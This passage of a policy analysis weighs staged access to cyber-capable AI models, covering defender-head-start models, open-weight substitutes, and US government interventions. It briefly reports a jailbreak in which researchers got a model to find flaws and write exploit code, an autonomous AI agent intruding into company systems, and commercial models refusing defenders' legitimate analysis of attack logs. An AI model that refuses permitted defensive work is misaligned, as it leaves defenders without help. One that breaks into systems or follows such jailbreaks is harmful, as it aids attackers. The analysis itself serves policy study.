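The fraction *m*/(*m* + *s*) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never ended. The expression in parentheses is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window ends.

Suppose defenders need two years on average (*m* = 0.5), attackers need three months (*s* = 4) and the window lasts a year. The chance of deploying in time is

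**0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) ≈ 0.11**

Extending the window would not help, since even a permanent one would give only 1 in 9. In a more favorable case, defenders need about five months (*m* = 2.5), attackers need a little over a year (*s* = 0.95) and the window lasts six months:

**2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−1.725)) ≈ 0.60**

Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers have no substitute, which is the same as setting *s* to zero. The table shows how much difference this makes.

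| Deployment rate *m* | Substitution rate *s* | Window *t* in years | Chance of deploying in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

In both of Commey's cases, doubling the deployment rate helps more than doubling the window. When the chance starts at 0.60, doubling the window to a year raises it to 0.70, while doubling the rate raises it to 0.80. When the chance starts at 0.11, doubling the window changes almost nothing, but doubling the rate raises it to 0.20.

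The formula describes one typical defender. It doesn't account for patches that don't work or for a selected defender leaking the AI model. It also leaves out how many people the protection covers, which Commey handles in a separate part of the mathematical model.

### How soon attackers find a substitute

The rates in these examples are illustrative. The best public evidence about substitutes comes from comparing open-weight models with the leading closed ones, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

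The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made this comparison for cyberattacks in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different measure and puts the gap for the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months.

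If skilled attackers needed six months on average to get a substitute, *s* would be 2, and the chance in the favorable case would fall from 0.60 to 0.50. But this calculation assumes that a substitute is equally likely to turn up at any time, including the first week. If attackers instead had to wait for an open-weight model that came out exactly six months later, they would have no substitute during the six-month window, and the chance would be 0.71. The average wait is the same in both cases, so a developer also needs to know how much the wait varies.

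The delay in open-weight releases is an imperfect guide to *s*. Attackers might steal a model sooner, or they might lack the hardware to run an open one. A public model with safeguards can also be a partial substitute for anyone able to get around them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a test on 898 real flaws in which Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, produced them for 120. Commey's model cannot represent a partial substitute, because attackers in it either have an adequate substitute or have none.

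A closer match came in November 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, two months after Mythos Preview. The tests measured breaking into networks, so they do not show that Kimi is as good at finding new flaws in a browser.

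The 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues recommended, based on their model, would have ended on September 22 if counted from Glasswing's announcement on April 7. If Kimi is an adequate substitute, the actual head start lasted about seven months, which is longer than they recommended but shorter than the year allowed for in earlier estimates.

### Whom withholding delays

Restricting a model also keeps it from defenders whom the developer has not selected. They too may look for a substitute, at a rate *d*. Commey shows that withholding delays these defenders more than skilled attackers exactly when

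**s > d**

To compare the two groups over time, Commey counts the years each can expect to have a comparable model, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate *r*, a group with substitution rate *x* can expect

**x / (r(x + r))**

weighted years. At Commey's example values of *s* = 0.95, *d* = 0.70 and *r* = 0.35, skilled attackers get 2.09 and excluded defenders 1.90. If both groups had the model from the start, each would get 2.86.

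There are reasons to think *s* is often larger. A criminal can use a stolen account, but a hospital has to obey the law and stay within its budget. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that price, a lack of computing infrastructure or another country's export decision can cut off a nation's defenders from the best models while its adversaries still have them. The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June showed how suddenly defenders can lose access.

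Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face. Commey recounts that when the company's staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers. The incident also shows that a skilled defender can find a substitute quickly.

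Commey treats the two groups' searches as independent, which doesn't fit the most important kind of substitute, an open-weight release, because it reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. The advantage then goes to whoever can run and use the model sooner. Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialized chips for the earlier Kimi K3, more than most small organizations on either side can obtain.

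In Mosk's study, Glasswing's corporate members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology companies, which could not join. Independent researchers, who also lacked access to Mythos Preview, seem to have moved away from members' code, where they now had to compete with the model. Those who had worked only on that code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Some of the fall may continue an earlier trend. If the shift is real, restricted access indirectly gave excluded companies some protection, an effect that neither mathematical model includes.

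### Casual misusers

The condition *s* > *d* is not enough to justify releasing a model, because people other than skilled attackers might also misuse it. Casual misusers would not steal a model or pay an intermediary, but they might try one that is free and easy to use.

At Commey's example rates, 61 percent of skilled attackers and 50 percent of excluded defenders would find a substitute within a year if the model were restricted. After a year, an immediate release would therefore have given a comparable model to the other 39 percent of skilled attackers and 50 percent of defenders, so defenders gain more. But casual misusers have almost no other way to get a comparable model, so release gives access to nearly all of them. If there are many of them and they do enough harm, restricting the model can be better even though it delays defenders more than skilled attackers.

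Defenders may also gain less because the model is more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps attackers slightly more because the model is five times as useful to them.

For the same reason, safeguards on open weights can be worthwhile even though experts can remove them. They still deter people who lack the skill or patience to do so. Whether they do more good than harm depends on how much casual misuse they prevent and how often they obstruct defenders.

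If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one does not reduce that state's abilities. Restricting release is then justified only if it prevents enough casual misuse, or enough permanent harm from weights that nobody can take back, to outweigh the help that defenders lose.

### Which policy wins

Commey compares four policies: keeping a model under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, and publishing them with few restrictions. The comparison includes both harm and the benefits of wider use, such as privacy and competition, two of the arguments people made for open image models.

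With Commey's starting values, the defender-first window performed slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. The best window lasted 1.72 years, but the model's maximum was two, and Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards ranked first in 43.6 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access ranked first in 7.7 percent of the combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 percent with wider ones, where it ranked first almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

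The table shows how often controlled access won when a single input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' substitution rate relative to defenders' | 25.3 percent | 12.9 percent |
| Harm from casual misuse | 2.5 percent | 38.2 percent |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5 percent | 6.5 percent |
| Loss if a controlled system fails or is captured | 25.8 percent | 12.7 percent |

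Casual misuse made the biggest difference, and the benefits of wider access mattered more than how quickly attackers found substitutes. People who agree about attackers could therefore still disagree about release because they value open access differently.

After Glasswing, Anthropic sold the public a hosted version of its strongest model with safeguards. Neither paper fully represents this kind of release. Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards for future work. Commey includes hosted models under controlled access but assumes that they reach far fewer defenders than open weights do. That assumption fits a vetted program better than a product with millions of users.

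The papers also suggest opposite reasons to distrust a developer's choice of how long the window lasts. Landolt and colleagues think a company may end it too early, because delay costs the company money while the benefits go to others. Commey points out that a company can also profit from restricting access, because customers subscribe and come to depend on it, and so may keep a model closed for too long. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether the company can earn as much from the selected defenders as it would from the public.

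### What would have to be measured

Commey lists six quantities that a developer would need for a real decision and that nobody has measured. For some there is partial evidence.

| Quantity | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Time skilled attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route | Delays between closed and open-weight models (AISI, Barry) |
| Time and money excluded defenders need to get one they may legally use | Single cases, such as Hugging Face |
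| Time from getting a model to having tested protection in place | Companies' repair times (Mosk) |
| Number of casual misusers whom public release adds, and the harm they do | No estimate in Commey's sources |
| Extra protection from wider access, and the relative cost of attack and defense | Prices of simulated attacks (AISI) |
| How often safeguards block legitimate defenders, and how long an exception takes | Reports of refusals, without a rate |

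The deployment rate is probably the easiest of these to improve on. Mosk found that before Glasswing, its members took 90 days or less to fix 28 percent of the flaws reported through one outside program. At a constant rate, that corresponds to an *m* of about 1.3, roughly half of Commey's 2.5. Using this value in the favorable case lowers the chance of deploying in time from 0.60 to 0.39. The conversion is rough because many companies release fixes on a fixed schedule rather than at a constant rate. Mosk found no sign that members became slower once they had the model, but the data don't include the time users take to install a fix after a company ships it.

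Mosk also looked for an effect on attacks. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws members disclosed, but mainly because members disclosed more flaws. The number exploited did not clearly change. The data could rule out a doubling of that number but not a smaller rise or fall, so they cannot show whether the head start prevented attacks.

Landolt and colleagues' model also needs the damage from a week of attacks and the cost of a week's delay. A developer that had both figures in dollars could calculate a window for its own AI model instead of using the 168 days.

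Commey recommends tying a window to concrete results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date alone. The developer would then have to record how quickly defenders were using their access. The window would still need a final deadline, since the slowest defenders might take years and attackers would keep looking for a substitute in the meantime.

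## Rules and company commitments on staged access

Commey recommends ending a restricted release when defenders have finished certain work. This requires someone to set the conditions and check that they are met, which developers have mostly done themselves. In June 2026, the US government also began to influence who gets a new model first and when the public can have it.

### What the companies have promised

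OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a published policy that requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. These frameworks deal mainly with whether a model is safe enough to release. For example, the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework let a model with certain dangerous abilities become generally available only after a company body had accepted the case for its safety. Before then, the company could still decide who used the model.

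A framework can therefore permit a much wider release than the public gets. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that its June 2026 model did not reach "Cyber Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in the company's framework. The model found bugs in Firefox and Chromium and the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Sam Altman said OpenAI had been planning an "open access launch", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The company gave the model to a small group first because the government asked it to.

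OpenAI and Anthropic both described how they would handle access that month.

| Question | OpenAI, for GPT-5.6 | Anthropic, for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access first? | Partners whose names OpenAI gave the government | Government testers, and vetted security users for the version with fewer safeguards |
| What happens before access widens? | More testing, and feedback on how often safeguards block honest work | Government tests of the model and its safeguards |
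| What result allows wider access? | None stated | None stated |
| What happens if someone finds a jailbreak? | OpenAI reproduces it, ranks it and fixes it | Anthropic investigates it, and starts temporary fixes immediately in the worst cases |

Google has described a similar order for its products, from staff to trusted testers to a small share of users.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said what result would lead it to delay the next stage or withdraw a model. OpenAI had not said this for GPT-2 in 2019 either. Companies have some reason to leave room for judgment, since the worst fault may be one nobody thought to measure. But if a company never says what a stage is for, outsiders cannot tell whether it ended the stage too soon.

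### The executive order of June 2

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order on early government access |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| June 26 | Some US organizations regain Mythos 5, and OpenAI begins a limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions |
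| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 9 | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to the public |

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early.

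In the order, the 30 days of access come before the model goes to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, although most repairs would happen then. In Landolt and colleagues' model, a defender with Mythos Preview takes about ten weeks to find one flaw and ship a patch. Thirty days is therefore enough time to test an AI model, but probably not to fix many of the flaws it finds.

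The order also addresses weaknesses of Project Glasswing. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws, confirm the findings and decide which patches come first. The clearinghouse could reduce duplicate reports to overworked maintainers, though someone would still have to write the patches.

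The order's threshold concerns only cyberattacks. It would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's sexualized images.

### Anthropic's forced withdrawal

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

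Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards and did not find a universal jailbreak. The Amazon method was not universal either.

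Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and wanted its product back. The government explained little. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

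Officials could not be sure on June 12 that the bypass was narrow, and a hosted model is easy to restore, which is an argument for acting first. However, they had a less drastic option. Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model. A demand for such a filter, with a deadline, would have let hundreds of millions of people keep using Fable for other work. (The filter has its own drawback, since Anthropic says it blocks more harmless coding requests than before.)

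Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first. This makes sense if the main question is who can use a model, because Mythos 5 returned only to a set of US organizations with the government's approval.

After the withdrawal, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. Their proposal scores each one on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
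- how many kinds of attack it allows
- how little work it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

The Amazon case shows that such a scale may be hard to use. If Anthropic's tests are right, the bypass would score low on the first point. But Anthropic also said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which anyone could do, so the bypass might score high on the last two. The June proposal did not explain how to combine the scores.

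### GPT-5.6's limited release

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. The government had never asked an American AI company to do this in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organizations got access at first.

OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the participants' names with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes the participants as customers the government had approved. OpenAI says it proposed names and officials gave feedback. Whether that counts as approval depends on whether OpenAI could have ignored an objection.

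The preview lasted 13 days. OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether honest users could still do their work. Twenty approved organizations could help answer the second question but hardly the first. If one customer in 1,000 would misuse the model, a random group of 20 would have only a 2 percent chance of including such a customer, and the government had presumably tried to exclude them. Evidence about attackers had to come from the testers OpenAI had hired to break the safeguards, and they could have done that work without customers having access.

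OpenAI did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. The company accepted the delay as the quickest route to a wide release.

### Whether this is licensing

The order states that it does not authorize any licensing requirement, under which a company would need permission before releasing a model. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official answered that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

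The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group much closer to the political right, calls the testing program a de facto and involuntary preapproval system.

A request can work like a rule if refusing it is risky enough. Let *q* be the chance that a refusal leads to a forced withdrawal, *K* the cost of that withdrawal and *D* the cost of the delay that the government wants. A company that cares only about money will agree whenever

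**q × K > D**

If a two-week delay costs $50 million and a forced withdrawal costs $500 million, a company should agree to the delay when it thinks the chance of a forced withdrawal is above 10 percent. Two weeks after Anthropic lost both its newest models, OpenAI had good reason to think the chance was higher.

The government can also pressure companies as a customer. A Lawfare article argues that agencies could refuse to buy from companies that don't join the voluntary program, so companies would have little choice even if the order's disclaimer is sincere.

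The official's denial seems accurate about GPT-5.6's formal position, but it fits Anthropic's case badly. In its June 30 letter, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" to export the two models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government had therefore required one for 18 days. American developers can release a model without permission, but they now know that the government may demand a license afterward.

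The legal basis is also disputed. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) had argued in May that the administration lacked the authority to make companies submit models for vetting, and proposed a voluntary program instead. Export controls avoided this limit by using an existing power. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the order itself relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, under which officials would be more accountable.

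### Secrecy and political favoritism

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that only large companies had read it and that open-source developers had mostly been left out. In September, the administration reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for the documents. It then declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

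Some secrecy is reasonable because the tests might show attackers which abilities the government fears most, but that does not explain hiding the procedure. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts that remain unclear, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because Britain's AISI has tested several of the models described here.

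Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which gives two hypothetical examples of abuse. An administration could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's, or it could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. As evidence of a motive, the article cites the administration's record of punishing critics and its legal fight with Anthropic, which began in February when the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply chain risk.

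This is a reason to worry about how the government might use its power, but it does not show that politics caused the June order. The administration also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, which suggests a wider concern about security. The Center itself acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Arbitrary decisions may be a more immediate problem than political ones. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be independent, and its findings will be a weaker check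 on political decisions if the people making those decisions also supervise its staff.

### Formal powers in Europe and Congress

Since August 2, 2026, EU law has allowed the European Commission to test general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Companies do not need the Commission's permission before a release. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives staged access as one example of a safety measure. A company might start with vetted API users or hold back a model's weights at first.

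The Commission could make a company stop offering a hosted model in Europe, much as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023, but it could not recall open weights.

In the United States, three major bills would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by December 4, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act goes furthest on release because it would create an open licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might find problems before a launch date is near.

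Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Anthropic wants the law to set out a transparent process. The Center would limit the president to temporary restrictions, require the government to disclose them, let companies challenge them in court and allow Congress to overturn them. A right of appeal would not have helped Anthropic much in June, because a court might have needed more than 18 days. But if officials had to give reasons that a judge might read, they would have to find out sooner whether other models could do the same thing.

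### Recommendations from standards work

Published guidance recommends stages but seldom specifies how long they should last. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists "structured access or staged release" among measures to reduce risk, alongside independent audits and attempts to break the model. It also advises developers to set limits on acceptable risk, check them at each major decision to proceed, and record which options they considered and why they chose one. Following this advice would fill the gap in OpenAI's and Anthropic's June statements.

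The second *International AI Safety Report* finds that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes. The *Framework* recommends hosted testing, like Z.AI's for GLM-5.3, and stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open weights than for hosted models.

A simple calculation shows how much stricter the limits might have to be. Suppose a model would cause harm *H* without safeguards, and a provider's safeguards prevent a share *b* of it. If society will tolerate harm *T*, the provider can host the model when

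**H × (1 − b) ≤ T**

but can publish the weights only when *H* itself is no greater than *T*, assuming that misusers remove every safeguard. If hosted safeguards prevent 90 percent of the harm, a hosted model can be ten times as dangerous as an open one for the same result. The true difference is probably smaller, since many casual misusers never remove safeguards. Nobody has agreed on a value for *T*, and the *Framework* says that developers and governments still lack risk thresholds made for open weights.

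| Recommendation | Has anyone tried it? | Evidence that it reduces harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access to a hosted model (Barrett and colleagues) | Yes, for DALL-E 2, Bing and Mythos Preview | Bing's preview exposed a fault that Microsoft then limited, but no study isolates the effect of stages |
| Hosted testing before open weights (*Framework*) | Yes, for Stable Diffusion and GLM-5.3 | Weak, and Stable Diffusion's test did not prevent abuse |
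| Stricter limits for open weights (*Framework*) | No agreed limits exist | Judgment |
| Government testing before release (White House) | Yes, for Fable 5 | It found no universal jailbreak, but the government still restricted the model three days after launch |
| A shared scale for jailbreaks (Anthropic) | Only in draft | Judgment |
| Written reasons for each release decision (Barrett and colleagues) | In part, through companies' safety reports | Judgment |

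### Competition

A company can shorten a voluntary stage when a rival gets ahead, as OpenAI's hurried launch of ChatGPT showed. Some policies allow for this. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework let the company relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. Doing this openly is more honest than quietly abandoning a promise, but the provision still lets the least careful developer weaken the others' safeguards.

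Competition has also shortened the government's review stage. In May, Trump withdrew a draft of the executive order hours before he was due to sign it because he was concerned that it would slow American companies in their race with China. Just Security reports that the draft allowed 90 days for government review and that the signed order allowed 30.

The consultancy Stratfor warns in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors develop and sell their own. A rule that bound every American developer would stop any of them from gaining an advantage over the others by skipping a stage, but foreign developers could still do so.

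How much a review helps foreign competitors depends on its length compared with the American lead. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyberattacks. A 30-day review would use up about 14 to 25 percent of that lead, while the 90 days in the draft would have used up 43 to 75 percent. The shorter review is therefore a fairly small sacrifice if it finds real problems, as long as the government does not add further delays for reasons it keeps secret.
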